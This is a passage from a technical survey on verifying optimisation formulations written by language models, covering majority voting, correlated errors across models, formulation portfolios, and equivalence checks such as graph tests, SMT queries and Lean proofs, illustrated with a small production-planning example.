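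*CP-SynC* (2026), which writes combinatorial problems in the modelling language MiniZinc, generates three candidates at a time. With some language models it uses temperature sampling, and with others it varies the prompt by supplying the original description, a refined version and a version with a plan added. Rewording the description can introduce a shared error, however. If the step that refines the telecoms description replaced "wavelength-kilometres consumed" with "total length of all paths", every formulation based on that version would have the wrong objective.

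A shared extraction step carries a similar risk. In Li and Hai's experiments, the extraction step always picks the most likely next word, so all eight candidates for a problem start from the same table of quantities. A limit missing from that table will probably be missing from all eight, even if they agree closely.

Different language models vary in their training as well as their random choices, so comparing their formulations is more likely to catch a misreading. Using different modelling languages mainly catches coding errors. If one language model writes the same formulation in Gurobi's Python interface and in MiniZinc, it is unlikely to reverse the same inequality in both programs, but a misreading of the description will appear in both. Comparing only the optimal values can miss even a coding error, such as the reversed rule about boats and planes in IndustryOR problem 71.

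A system can also use sampling and rewording in sequence. *When to Vote, When to Rewrite* (2026) studies reasoning problems in general and samples answers in stages. If the answers agree at either of two checks, the system stops sampling and takes a vote. Otherwise, it rewrites the problem and solves the new version once. For an optimisation problem, asking the user might be better than rewriting, since persistent disagreement can mean that the description is ambiguous.

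### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose each formulation is right 60% of the time, and a system generates five. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

$$
\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.6^{k}\, 0.4^{5-k} \approx 0.683,
$$

so a majority is right on 68% of problems. The chance that a unanimous result is right depends on whether wrong answers coincide. In the worst case they always do, and then

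$$
P(\text{right} \mid \text{all five agree}) = \frac{0.6^5}{0.6^5 + 0.4^5} = \frac{0.078}{0.088} \approx 0.88 .
$$

Now suppose that on 20% of problems the description contains a phrase that the language model always misreads in the same way. On the other 80%, each formulation is right 75% of the time, independently. The accuracy of a single formulation is still 0.8 × 0.75 = 60%, so a benchmark that scores one answer per problem would not distinguish this case from independent errors. But a unanimous result is now much less reliable:

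$$
P(\text{right} \mid \text{all five agree}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.75^5}{0.8 \times 0.75^5 + 0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.25^5} \approx \frac{0.190}{0.391} \approx 0.49 .
$$

| | Independent errors | Shared misreading on 20% of problems |
|---|---|---|
| One formulation is right | 60% | 60% |
| A majority of five is right | 68% | 72% |
| All five agree | 9% of problems | 39% of problems |
| Right when all five agree | 88% | 49% |
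| Majority right with very many samples | approaches 100% | approaches 80% |

The shared misreading makes voting slightly better, because the remaining problems are easier. But it makes unanimity almost worthless as a sign of correctness, because about half of the unanimous results come from problems that the language model misreads every time.

A stricter agreement rule can make accepted answers less reliable when the formulations share a misreading. In this example, 70% of accepted answers are right if at least four of five formulations must agree, compared with 49% if all five must agree and 18% if the system generates ten and all ten must agree. The share falls because ten formulations rarely all avoid a slip on problems the system can read correctly, so most of the unanimous results come from misread problems, where the formulations always agree.

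The same numbers give a detection rate and a false alarm rate for a check that flags a formulation unless all five agree. With independent errors, it would flag 97% of faulty formulations but also 87% of correct ones. With the shared misreading, it would flag only 50% of faulty formulations and 68% of correct ones. Requiring fewer formulations to agree would reduce false alarms, but no rule based on agreement can flag a misreading that every formulation shares.

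### What voting gained on optimisation problems

Li and Hai generated eight candidates for each problem in four benchmarks. The first was greedy, meaning the language model always picked the most likely next word, and the other seven used a temperature of 0.8. The table gives the share of problems on which the greedy candidate had the right value, the share on which the majority did, and the share on which at least one of the eight did. The last share is the upper limit for any method of choosing among the eight.

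| Generator | Benchmark | Greedy | Majority of eight | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | NL4OPT | 35.1% | 39.3% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MAMO EasyLP | 37.7% | 43.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MAMO ComplexLP | 11.7% | 12.5% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IndustryOR | 5.7% | 6.8% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | NL4OPT | 82.4% | 83.2% | 87.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MAMO EasyLP | 83.6% | 84.7% | 86.3% |
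| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MAMO ComplexLP | 21.1% | 22.1% | 24.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | IndustryOR | 25.9% | 27.1% | 32.9% |

With Qwen2.5-7B, voting helped a little on the easy benchmarks. On NL4OPT, the greedy candidate was wrong on 37 problems where another candidate was right, and voting gave a net gain of 10 problems. On IndustryOR, the three percentages correspond to five, six and eight problems out of 88, so voting gained only one problem.

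DeepSeek-V4-Flash was far more accurate, but voting added only about one point on every benchmark. On IndustryOR, two thirds of the problems had no correct candidate. The eight candidates, all generated by one language model using one pipeline, mostly succeeded or failed together. If each had independently had a 26% chance of being correct, at least one would have been correct on about 91% of problems, compared with the actual 32.9%. Much of that gap arises because some problems are harder than others, so it does not show how often the candidates made the same mistake.

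Li and Hai list 38 cases in which six of eight candidates agreed on a value that differed from the benchmark's published answer. Either the candidates shared an error or the published answer was wrong. Li and Hai don't determine which, and these benchmarks are known to contain wrong answers.

Voting also supplies answers for training language models. In the OptiMind study, Zhang and colleagues sampled 64 solutions to each training problem, prompting with hints about common errors, and used the majority value as the label. On one collection of 2,700 problems, 602 of the new answers differed from the originals. A language model trained on single solutions was less accurate than one trained on voted solutions, which suggests that voting removed some mistakes.

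Zhu and colleagues go further and use no trusted answers. Their method rewards a language model during training for each formulation that falls in the largest group. They report better accuracy than with other training methods that use no labels, and point out that a formulation outside the group isn't necessarily wrong. However, the reward can't distinguish a correct majority from a shared misreading, so where most formulations share a misreading, training would make it more consistent. Agreement among the trained language model's formulations would then be even weaker evidence that they are correct.

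### How often language models make the same mistake

Evidence on formulations comes mainly from the OptiMind study, in which Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B repeated certain errors across related problems. For instance, it would swap the signs of inflow and outflow in balance constraints, leave out the constraints that link a facility's opening to its use, or require whole numbers where the text allowed fractions. The researchers turned these errors into short hints for each class of problem.

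The hints also typically raised the accuracy of the tested language models from other families, by 3.3 to 12.1 points on MAMO-Complex and by 0.9 to 5.6 points on IndustryOR. Even GPT-5 gained up to 4.7 points on MAMO-Complex, though it did slightly worse on a third benchmark. These gains suggest that different language models share some formulation errors, but the evidence is indirect because a hint can also improve a formulation in ways unrelated to the error that inspired it.

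Direct measurements of how strongly errors are correlated come from subjects other than optimisation modelling. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) used questions on mathematics, science and general knowledge. A correlation of 0 means that errors are independent, and 1 means that they always occur together. The correlation was 0.68 between repeated samples from one language model, 0.52 between different language models from the same family, and 0.47 between language models from different families. Using different language models therefore reduces the correlation but leaves most of it in place.

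These correlations record whether two answers are both wrong. To mislead a vote, the wrong answers also have to be the same. Liu's formula for the chance that all M members of a panel give one wrong answer keeps the two apart:

$$
P = s^{M} \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1 ,
$$

where a is the average accuracy, ρ is the correlation of errors and s is the chance that a wrong answer is the common wrong answer. The product is the chance that all M are wrong. For five formulations that are each right 60% of the time, it is 1% with independent errors, 16% at a correlation of 0.47 and 25% at 0.68.

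The reliability of a unanimous result then depends mostly on s. At a correlation of 0.47, the result is right 68% of the time if all wrong answers coincide (s = 1), 78% if s is 0.9 and 99% if s is 0.5. An estimate of s for optimisation problems would therefore be very useful. One reason to expect it to be lower than on a multiple-choice test is that an optimal value can be any number, so random slips will usually give different wrong answers. But every formulation that omits the plant's inspection limit gives exactly 900, and omitted constraints are among the most common faults.

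Liu's results show the same dependence on the type of question. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, four language models agreed unanimously on 85% of the questions, and 99.5% of those answers were right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, only 76.9% of the unanimous answers were right. Liu found that the models had often made unanimous errors by applying the same convention, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit. Formulations can go wrong in the same way, for example if every model assumes the standard version of a scheduling problem but the client has an unusual rule.

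Computer programs are closer to formulations than multiple-choice answers are. Liu also ran generated programs on the same inputs and grouped those that gave identical outputs. When all the programs agreed, they passed a separate set of tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they disagreed. *Using Semantic Distance to Estimate Uncertainty in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) also takes into account how much the programs differ. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, its two distance scores correlated with the programs' test results at about −0.6, compared with −0.24 for semantic entropy, a common measure. Both studies suggest that agreement is a useful signal for code, but short programming exercises usually specify the task more completely than a client's description of a planning problem does.

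In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), language models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right. Their majority vote was right on 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A user who knows which model is best may therefore do better without a vote, though disagreement from the other models can still be a warning.

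Using better language models may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models had more strongly correlated errors. It also found that two language models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. Choosing language models from different companies therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors will be independent.

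*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested whether agreement among repeated samples indicates that an answer is correct. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course wrote their own prompts and sampled 50 answers to each question, for a total of 265,000. Agreement was always positively related to correctness, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. They were consistently higher for competition problems with whole-number answers than for GPQA's four-option questions, which fits the idea that wrong answers vary more when they aren't limited to a few options.

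When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers to a GPQA question agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate, and its high-agreement answers to the same questions were wrong 36% of the time. On 28% of the questions, GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them, even though their prompts differed. A newer model would get more of these questions right, but the result shows that a language model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. Anyone who uses agreement to decide when to abstain should therefore first measure how often high-agreement answers are right on similar problems with known answers.

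### Offering several formulations

A vote discards the minority formulations, even when the faithful one is among them. In *Generating Robust Portfolios of Optimization Models using Large Language Models*, Straitouri, Kim and Tambe (2026) instead give the user a short list of formulations, called a portfolio, to choose from.

A generator first writes many formulations, which gives each distinct one, o, a probability p(o). An evaluator then ranks them by how well they fit the description. Starting from the top of the ranking, the method adds formulations to the portfolio until their combined probability reaches 1 − α, where the user chooses α. The size of the portfolio is

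$$
k^{*} = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k} p(o_{(i)}) \ge 1 - \alpha \Big\},
$$

where o₍ᵢ₎ is the formulation in place i of the evaluator's ranking.

Suppose that, for the plant, the generator writes the faithful formulation with probability 0.35, the one with no inspection limit with probability 0.30, the one with swapped machine-hours with probability 0.20, and the one with the invented cap with probability 0.15. With α = 0.3, the portfolio's total probability must reach 0.70. A good evaluator ranks the faithful formulation first, so the portfolio includes it. Even if a terrible evaluator ranks it last, the portfolio must include it because the other three add up to only 0.65. The portfolio always contains any formulation with a probability above α. If the faithful formulation had a probability of 0.20, the terrible evaluator would leave it out.

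The formal guarantee compares the portfolio with a person's ranking of the candidates. If the evaluator's ranking is identical to the person's, a portfolio of k formulations contains exactly the person's top k. Even if the evaluator's ranking differs, the portfolio contains at least one of the top k, provided α is below one half and the generator never gives a better candidate a lower probability than a worse one. If the portfolio contained none of the top k, those k candidates would together be at least as probable as the portfolio, which has a probability of at least 1 − α. The two probabilities would then add up to at least 2 − 2α, which is impossible because it is more than 1.

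This guarantee is fairly weak. With a portfolio of eight, it ensures only one of the eight best candidates, which may be neither the best nor faithful. It also assumes that the generator is no more likely to write a wrong formulation than the right one, which is false when a misreading is common. The evaluator could still select the faithful formulation if the generator wrote it, but an evaluator based on the same language model may misread the problem in the same way.

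Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on 25 written problems, with 50 candidate formulations for each. GPT-5.4-nano served as both generator and evaluator. The larger GPT-5.4, which could see the reference solution, then scored the formulations. In the method's portfolios of two to eight formulations, the worst formulation scored higher on average than the worst in a random selection of the same size. Ranking with the evaluator worked better than ranking by the generator's probabilities alone. No people took part, so the experiment doesn't show whether a user would pick the right formulation.

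The generator also assigns its probabilities to particular texts, so two versions that differ only in the order of their terms count as separate candidates and could fill two places in a portfolio. Astorga, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Autoformulation of Mathematical Optimization Models Using LLMs*, remove such duplicates with an SMT solver while searching for formulations. In a portfolio, one could merge the duplicates and add their probabilities, so that the user sees only real alternatives.

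The user also needs to see how the alternatives differ. A plant manager can do little with two pages of code and the values 780 and 900. If the system adds that the plan worth 900 needs ten hours of inspection and the plan worth 780 needs eight, the manager can choose between them without knowing any mathematics.

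## Deciding whether two formulations state the same problem

Voting compares answers, but an answer is only one of the many decisions a formulation allows, so two formulations can give the same answer and still differ on the others. A stricter check compares the formulations themselves.

Benchmarks supply a trusted reference formulation to compare against. Deployed systems have no such reference, but they often produce two formulations that can be compared with each other. Many systems write formulas first and then code, and an agent may rewrite a slow model to make it solve faster. A comparison can establish that the two formulations state the same problem, but not that it is the problem the user wants solved.

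### Comparing optimal values

The simplest test is to solve both formulations and compare the optimal values, but it can both accept wrong formulations and reject correct ones. In the plant example, it accepts the formulation with the invented cap and rejects the one with the doubled objective, which is harmless.

Li and Hai measured how often a faulty formulation still has the correct optimal value. They inserted faults of eight kinds, one at a time, into 326 correct formulations, which gave 5,545 mutants. Of these, 1,321 (23.8%) kept the correct optimal value, so a benchmark that compares optimal values would have accepted them even if all its reference values were correct. The share was 42% for omitted constraints, 33% for figures swapped between two products and 5% for reversed inequalities. In an LP, omitting a constraint can change the optimum only if the constraint was binding. Reversing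 one usually either rules out the old optimum or lets the solver go past the limit.

They also doubled the objective in each of the 326 formulations. Only 5% kept the same optimal value, which can happen only when that value is zero. A check that compares optimal values would have rejected the other 95%.

*ORSMT* reports a larger share of misses for a different set of edits. Of 10,781 edited formulations that it proved different from the originals, 4,721 (44%) had the same optimal value. It also found that in 298 of 2,926 cases, deleting a constraint left the problem unchanged because the other constraints already implied it. Some of Li and Hai's 1,321 mutants may be harmless in the same way, at least with the current data.

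### Comparing structure

A formulation can also be drawn as a graph. *EquivaMap* (Zhai, Lawless and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual construction, which has a node for each variable and each constraint, and a line between a variable and each constraint it appears in. Labels record the coefficients, limits and directions of the inequalities. The plant's graph has two variable nodes, two constraint nodes and four lines. ORGEval, which Li and Hai describe as a graph test against a human-written reference, uses this approach.

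The standard way to compare two such graphs is the Weisfeiler-Lehman test. Each node starts with a label based on its figures. In every round, it gets a new label that combines its old one with those of its neighbours. If the two graphs have different collections of labels after any round, they don't match. If the collections stay the same, the graphs usually match, although some graphs that differ also pass the test. The labels contain actual numbers, so the result applies only to the data instance tested.

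A graph test would detect the plant's invented cap, because the cap adds a node or changes a label. But it would also reject many harmless rewrites. For example, writing the inspection limit as x + y + s = 8, where s ≥ 0 is the unused time, adds a variable without changing which plans are possible. In Zhai and colleagues' experiments, the test rejected every equivalent pair, including those that differed only in units. In *SOVER*, Bhattacharyya and Baranwal (2026) ran a version that accepted all 243 pairs with a rescaled objective, so the outcome depends on which labels an implementation compares.

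Ignoring names can also hide a fault. Suppose housings and brackets earned the same profit. The formulation with swapped machine-hours would then have the same graph as the faithful one, with the housings node in one matching the brackets node in the other. A test that compared only the graphs would accept it, and the plant would receive a plan it couldn't carry out.

### Mapping solutions from one formulation to the other

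Zhai and colleagues propose a test that allows the two formulations to look quite different. They call formulation B quasi-Karp equivalent to formulation A if an algorithm can find a mapping f that turns every optimal solution of B into an optimal solution of A. Both the algorithm and f must run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Otherwise f could solve A from scratch without using the solution of B.

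This loophole remains for LPs because a program can solve an LP in polynomial time, so any two LPs with optimal solutions would count as equivalent. Zhai and colleagues say the definition is meaningful only for harder problems, and their system, EquivaMap, allows only linear mappings.

The definition also requires only that every optimum of the new formulation be an optimum of the original, not the reverse. A new formulation therefore passes even if modellers have added constraints that remove some, but not all, of the optimal solutions, which they sometimes do so that the solver has fewer solutions to search through.

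In EquivaMap, a language model reads descriptions of the variables in formulations A and B and proposes a mapping from B's variables to A's. A solver finds one optimal solution of B, and the program applies the mapping to it. The program checks that the result satisfies A's constraints and reaches A's optimal value. It makes three attempts and accepts the pair as equivalent if any of them succeeds.

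For the plant, the mapping leaves x and y unchanged. The formulation with the doubled objective passes, as it should, because its optimal plan (2, 6) earns 780 in the faithful formulation. The formulation with the invented cap has the same optimal plan, so it also passes. A better mapping would not prevent this, because the capped formulation meets the definition at today's profits.

The program also tests only one optimal solution, but the definition covers all of them. If both products again earn 120 dollars and B omits the machine limit, every plan with eight items is optimal in B. B passes if the solver returns eight brackets, because that plan is feasible and optimal in the faithful formulation, but fails if the solver returns eight housings, because they need 16 machine-hours.

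Zhai and colleagues report 100% accuracy on all nine kinds of change in a dataset they built. However, most of the non-equivalent pairs were easy to recognise, because one formulation came from an unrelated problem or lacked a binding constraint. Bhattacharyya and Baranwal later ran the released code with several newer language models and got 88.8% of 2,178 pairs right. Most of the errors came from inaccurate or incomplete mappings.

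Bai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RPX*, extend the mapping to every feasible solution. They require that any feasible solution of either formulation can be converted into a feasible solution of the other with an objective value no worse. A file called a certificate contains the conversion rules and a proof that they work, and a small program checks it with exact arithmetic. The program accepted certificates for all 240 problems in a standard collection of difficult MILPs, the largest with 27.3 million non-zero coefficients. The median check took 0.3 seconds, not counting the time spent writing the certificate.

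This sounds much stricter than comparing optimal values, but for MILPs it is logically the same condition. If the optimal values are equal, one can convert every solution of A into B's best solution, which is never worse. In the plant, that means converting every valid plan into (2, 6), which the invented cap allows. A short calculation proves that no valid plan earns more:

$$
120x + 90y = 60(x+y) + 30(2x+y) \le 60 \cdot 8 + 30 \cdot 10 = 780 .
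$$

RPX could therefore certify the capped formulation, and it would reject the doubled one because the values differ. It adds a proof of equal values for models that may take very long to solve, and a way to turn a solution of the rewritten model into a solution of the original.

That suits its purpose of checking an agent's rewrite of a model that people already trust. Useful rewrites often remove decisions that nobody would choose, such as paying to open a transport link and then sending nothing through it. Bai and colleagues say that faithfulness to a written description needs separate validation.

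### Searching for a decision on which they differ

A formulation determines which decisions are allowed and how they rank. Two formulations that match in both respects have the same optimal solutions. An SMT solver can test whether they match by searching for a counterexample. If none exists, the solver can often prove it, and the proof covers every decision, even when there are infinitely many.

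*ORSMT* uses this method to compare the written formulas, A, with the model that the code passes to the solver, B. It records B while the code is running, after the program has expanded all its loops. It then fills in the figures for one data instance, matches the variables by name and type, and asks three questions:

1. Is there a decision that is feasible in A but not in B?
2. Is there a decision that is feasible in B but not in A?
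3. Is there a pair of decisions, feasible in both, that the two objectives rank differently?

In symbols, the third question asks for decisions x and y in both feasible regions such that

$$
(x \succ_A y \ \text{and}\ y \succeq_B x) \quad \text{or} \quad (x \succ_B y \ \text{and}\ y \succeq_A x),
$$

where ≻ means "is strictly better than" and ⪰ means "is at least as good as". A strict preference in one formulation that becomes a tie in the other also counts as a difference.

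The table gives possible answers when A is the faithful formulation of the plant. The formulation in the last row omits the profit on brackets from its objective.

| Formulation B | Feasible only in A | Feasible only in B | Ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection limit omitted | None | (0, 10) | None |
| Inspection limit reversed | (0, 0) | (0, 10) | None |
| Machine-hours swapped | (0, 8) | (8, 0) | None |
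| Invented cap, y ≤ 6 | (0, 8) | None | None |
| Objective doubled | None | None | None |
| Objective 120x | None | None | (0, 8) and (0, 0) |

The plan (0, 8) is a witness against the invented cap because it satisfies every constraint of the faithful formulation but the cap forbids it. The answers also help identify the fault, since an omitted constraint can only allow extra decisions, an invented one can only remove them, and a reversed one usually does both. Asking both of the first two questions is therefore important. In *ORSMT*'s experiments, a test in only one direction missed all 2,330 edits that tightened a limit.

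Doubling the objective doesn't count as a difference under the third question. A separate query checks whether any decision has different objective values in the two formulations. It finds such a decision, (2, 6), which is worth 780 in one formulation and 1,560 in the other. The difference matters to a user who needs a profit forecast, but not to one who cares only about the plan.

Two empty feasible regions are equal, which could make infeasible formulations appear to match, so *ORSMT* checks separately that each formulation has at least one feasible decision. If only one formulation uses an auxiliary variable, such as the unused inspection time s, a decision counts as feasible when some value of that variable makes the constraints hold. Formulations can then match even if they use different auxiliary variables.

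*ORSMT* also examines individual constraints. The code is missing a written constraint if it allows a decision that violates that constraint. It has an extra constraint if one of its constraints rules out a decision that the formulas allow. A constraint is redundant if no decision can violate it while satisfying all the others. A cap of nine brackets would be redundant in the plant because the inspection limit already prevents more than eight. *ORSMT* deletes redundant constraints one at a time because deleting every copy of a repeated constraint at once would remove the rule.

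The final group of queries tests whether the reported plan is feasible, whether it has the reported value, and whether a better plan exists, allowing for a small rounding error.

The queries show how IndustryOR problem 71 could have the right optimal value even though its rule about boats and planes is reversed. The best plan is to make 89 trains and no boats or planes, which satisfies the rule in either direction. But making one plane and nothing else satisfies the formulas and not the code, while making one boat and one train satisfies the code and not the formulas.

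*ORSMT* also uses its exact queries to evaluate the weaker tests, on 562 pairs that it proved different and 787 that it proved equivalent. Comparing optimal values detected 56% of the different pairs and accepted 78% of the equivalent ones. Comparing optimal decisions detected 64% and accepted 72%. The graph test detected every different pair but accepted only 288 (37%) of the equivalent ones, the same as the number of pairs that differed only in names or order.

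Much like *ORSMT*, Bhattacharyya and Baranwal's system, SOVER, certifies that two formulations have equal feasible regions and the same ranking of all feasible decisions. The main difference is that a language model proposes how the variables and parameters correspond, so the two formulations can use different variables. SOVER classified 2,173 of 2,178 pairs correctly. The SMT queries took 0.03 seconds on average, out of about 7 seconds for the whole process. SOVER can reject two equivalent formulations if the proposed mapping is wrong. For nonlinear problems, it uses a different solver and proves only that the optimal solutions match within a small tolerance.

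The same kind of query can save work while a system is still writing a formulation. Astorga and colleagues' system builds a formulation in four stages: the parameters and variables, the objective, the equalities and finally the inequalities. At each stage a language model proposes several candidates, which become branches of a search. In the last three stages, an SMT solver compares each pair of candidates and discards duplicates, such as 2x + 3y and 3y + 2x, so that the search doesn't explore the same formulation twice. The solver can only compare candidates that use the same variables, so a language model removes duplicates at the first stage.

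If the SMT solver can't decide whether two candidates are equivalent, Astorga and colleagues keep both. Keeping a duplicate wastes some effort at worst, whereas deleting a candidate by mistake could remove the faithful formulation. A verifier has to treat an undecided query differently, so *ORSMT* doesn't certify a pair if it can't decide a required query.

### Proofs for every set of data

The checks above compare formulations with specific figures filled in. Code that sets the profit on a bracket to 90, instead of reading it from the data, therefore passes as long as the profit is still 90. SOVER can handle symbolic parameters, but its experiments fixed the number of variables, so the results cover only models of that size.

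*FLARE* (Robbins, Lawless and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty extra constraint that passed the test of the language-model system that proposed it. The constraint was meant to speed up the solver on the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest tour that visits every city once and returns to the start. It forbids any closed loop of three cities that includes the first one. This is harmless with four or more cities, because such a loop would leave out a city, but with exactly three the loop is the whole tour, so the constraint removes every solution.

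FLARE looks for a proof that covers all data instances. It requires a rule that converts every feasible solution of formulation A into a feasible solution of formulation B, and another that converts every feasible solution of B into one of A. A strictly increasing function must also convert the objective values of one formulation into those of the other. An agent based on a language model translates both formulations into the proof language Lean and tries to write the proof, and Lean checks every step.

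The doubled objective would meet this definition, using the function that doubles a number. The invented cap would not if the proof has to cover all possible profits. For example, at a profit of 130 dollars per bracket, the best plan earns 1,040 dollars without the cap and 1,020 dollars with it.

FLARE was right on all 54 pairs of formulations for hard problems, while comparing optimal values was right on 83.3% and EquivaMap on 81.5%. Only 12 of the pairs were not equivalent, so the test measures FLARE's ability to find proofs more than its ability to resist bad ones. A language model that received the same definition and answered directly, without a proof, was also right on every pair in three runs, so FLARE's proofs added certainty but no accuracy on this benchmark. Answering directly took about 14 seconds and cost 5 cents per pair, compared with almost seven minutes and $1.18 for FLARE.

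That certainty applies only if the translation into Lean is correct. A specialist who reviewed all 109 formulations in the benchmark line by line found no translation errors. A missing proof doesn't show that two formulations differ, because the agent may have failed to find one. With DeepSeek V4 Pro instead of Claude Opus 5, accuracy fell to 79.6%.

The table compares the criteria on the two versions of the plant for which comparing values gives the wrong answer. "Rejects" in the last row means that no proof exists.

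| Criterion | What it covers | Invented cap | Doubled objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal optimal values | One data instance | Accepts | Rejects |
| No-worse conversion both ways (Bai and colleagues) | One data instance | Accepts | Rejects |
| Same graph | One data instance | Rejects | Depends on the labels |
| Mapped optimum (Zhai and colleagues) | One data instance | Accepts | Accepts |
| Same feasible region and ranking (*ORSMT*) | One data instance | Rejects | Accepts |
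| Proof of reformulation (Robbins and colleagues) | All data instances | Rejects | Accepts |

### How often formulas and code disagree

*ORSMT* tested six sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote formulas and code for 3,034 problems from twelve benchmarks, which gave 18,204 pairs of formulas and code. *ORSMT* certified 7,867 pairs (43%) as equal and refuted 1,905 (10%). Most of the others could not be compared because they lacked usable formulas or working code. In 904 cases the queries remained unresolved.

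The share of outputs whose formulas and code disagreed fell from 33.2% for the smallest language model to 3.4% for the largest. Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, so current models probably make this mistake even less often. *ORSMT* could fully compare the constraints in 951 pairs. The code added a restriction in 546 of them and omitted one in 415, and some pairs had both faults.

A separate experiment measured speed on the largest available code model for each problem. *ORSMT* decided 94.6% of the 3,034 problems within ten seconds. Of the 165 it didn't decide, 134 had no code model to examine. But half of the problems had fewer than five constraints, and the success rate fell as models grew.

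| Constraints | Problems | Decided within ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 1,508 | 100% |
| 5–24 | 946 | 99.6% |
| 25–99 | 345 | 99.4% |
| 100–999 | 87 | 82.8% |
| 1,000 or more | 14 | 28.6% |

The last figure is only 4 problems out of 14, so it is a rough estimate. Still, a real company's planning model can easily have thousands of constraints, so the overall rate of 94.6% is a poor guide to how the method would perform on one.

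Using only some of the constraints can speed up the queries. Suppose the question is whether B enforces the inspection limit. If a few of B's constraints already make a violation impossible, adding the rest can't make it possible, so B enforces the limit. If those few allow a violation, the program has to check whether the solution that violates the limit also satisfies the other constraints. On models with 1,000 to 10,000 constraints, this reduced the median query time from 11.8 seconds to 0.3. On models with at least a million constraints, none of the 20 queries that used every constraint finished.

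### Requirements that both formulations omit

If the formulas and the code omit the same requirement, they still match, and *ORSMT* certifies the pair.

One of its examples is a benchmark problem about buying tour packages at the lowest cost, subject to two capacity limits and two minimum quality requirements. The smallest language model left both quality requirements out of the formulas and the code. It also left one capacity limit out of the formulas but included it in the code. Comparing the formulas with the code reveals only the capacity error, because the quality requirements are missing from both. After the missing limit is added to the formulas, both give the same best plan, which is to buy nothing at a cost of zero. With the quality requirements included, the cheapest plan costs 16,300.

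*ORSMT* therefore has a separate check against the source. It represents each requirement as a condition under which it applies, a rule that must then hold, and the passage that states it. The SMT solver looks for a feasible decision that meets the condition but breaks the rule. If the formulas and the code both lacked the plant's inspection limit, the solver could return (0, 10) for each.

This check tests whether a formulation enforces the stated requirements but not whether it adds others. The plant formulation with the invented cap would pass, because every plan it allows also satisfies the inspection and machine limits. A formulation that allowed only the plan of making nothing would pass too. The query doesn't involve the objective either, so it would miss an error such as GPT-5.6-Sol's misreading of the telecoms goal.

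The check also depends on where the requirements come from. For benchmark problems, *ORSMT* can take them from the published reference formulation, which a user in deployment doesn't have. Without a reference, the requirements are extracted from the text and are only proposals for review. *ORSMT* marks requirements it can't translate as undecided rather than passed, but, like back-translation, it can't check a requirement that the extraction missed.

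Even a reference formulation can include constraints that the description doesn't require. In an audit of 654 pairs, *ORSMT* certified 293 against all their source requirements, refuted 129 and left 232 undecided. Of the 129 refutations, 75 concerned only symmetry rules, which modellers add to exclude interchangeable solutions, such as using the second of two identical vans before the first. A formulation without such a rule can still be faithful to the description.

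*ORSMT* also tried having a language model compare formulations with the original text. The model received the description, the formulation and its optimal plan for each of 1,452 formulations whose optimal values could be compared with the benchmarks. When asked for one overall judgment, it flagged only 11 of the 576 formulations with wrong answers. When asked to go through every constraint and quote the sentence behind it, it flagged 410 of the 576 (71%), but also 373 of the 876 with right answers (43%). Some of those 373 may have had real faults that didn't affect the optimal value, so the actual false alarm rate could be lower.

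## Test instances with known answers

People who can't write a formulation may still know the right answer in particular cases. A plant manager knows that the plant can't finish anything on a day without inspectors, and a dispatcher knows that yesterday's delivery routes were possible because the drivers completed them. Each of these facts can become a test that checks whether the formulation gives the known answer for that case. Such a test is sound, meaning that every faithful formulation passes it, if the expected answer is right and the comparison allows for ties and changes of unit.

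### Answers that need no formulation

Suppose the plant's profits were 60 dollars on a housing and 90 on a bracket. A bracket would then earn more than a housing and need the same inspection time and half the machine time, so replacing any housing with a bracket would raise the profit. The best plan is therefore to make only brackets, and eight hours of inspection are enough for eight, so the answer is (0, 8), worth 720 dollars. Finding it took no variables or inequalities. The version with the invented cap returns (2, 6), worth 660 dollars, so this test exposes a fault that doesn't change the answer at the original profits.

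Similar reasoning works when the profit is 140 dollars per housing and 60 per bracket. A housing then earns 70 dollars per machine-hour and a bracket 60, so ten machine-hours can earn at most 700 dollars. Making five housings earns that amount and leaves some inspection time unused.

Answers can also come from an instance small enough to list every plan. With two hours of inspection and three machine-hours, the plant has only five whole-number plans: nothing, one housing, one bracket, two brackets, or one of each. At the original profits, one of each is best and earns 210. An extreme case can be even simpler. With no inspection hours, the only possible plan is to make nothing.

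The table shows how the altered versions of the plant do on these four tests. Each test calculates the profit from the returned plan and ignores the objective value the solver reports. The version with the doubled objective therefore passes, and two plans that tie for best both count as right.

| Version | Profits 60 and 90 | Profits 140 and 60 | Two inspection hours, three machine-hours | No inspection hours |
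|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known answer | (0, 8), 720 | (5, 0), 700 | (1, 1), 210 | (0, 0), 0 |
| Inspection limit omitted | (0, 10), 900 | Passes | (0, 3), 270 | (0, 10), 900 |
| Inspection limit reversed | (0, 10), 900 | (2, 6), 640 | (0, 3), 270 | (0, 10), 900 |
| Machine-hours swapped | (6, 2), 540 | (8, 0), 1,120 | (2, 0), 240 | Passes |
| Invented cap, y ≤ 6 | (2, 6), 660 | Passes | Passes | Passes |
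| Objective doubled | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

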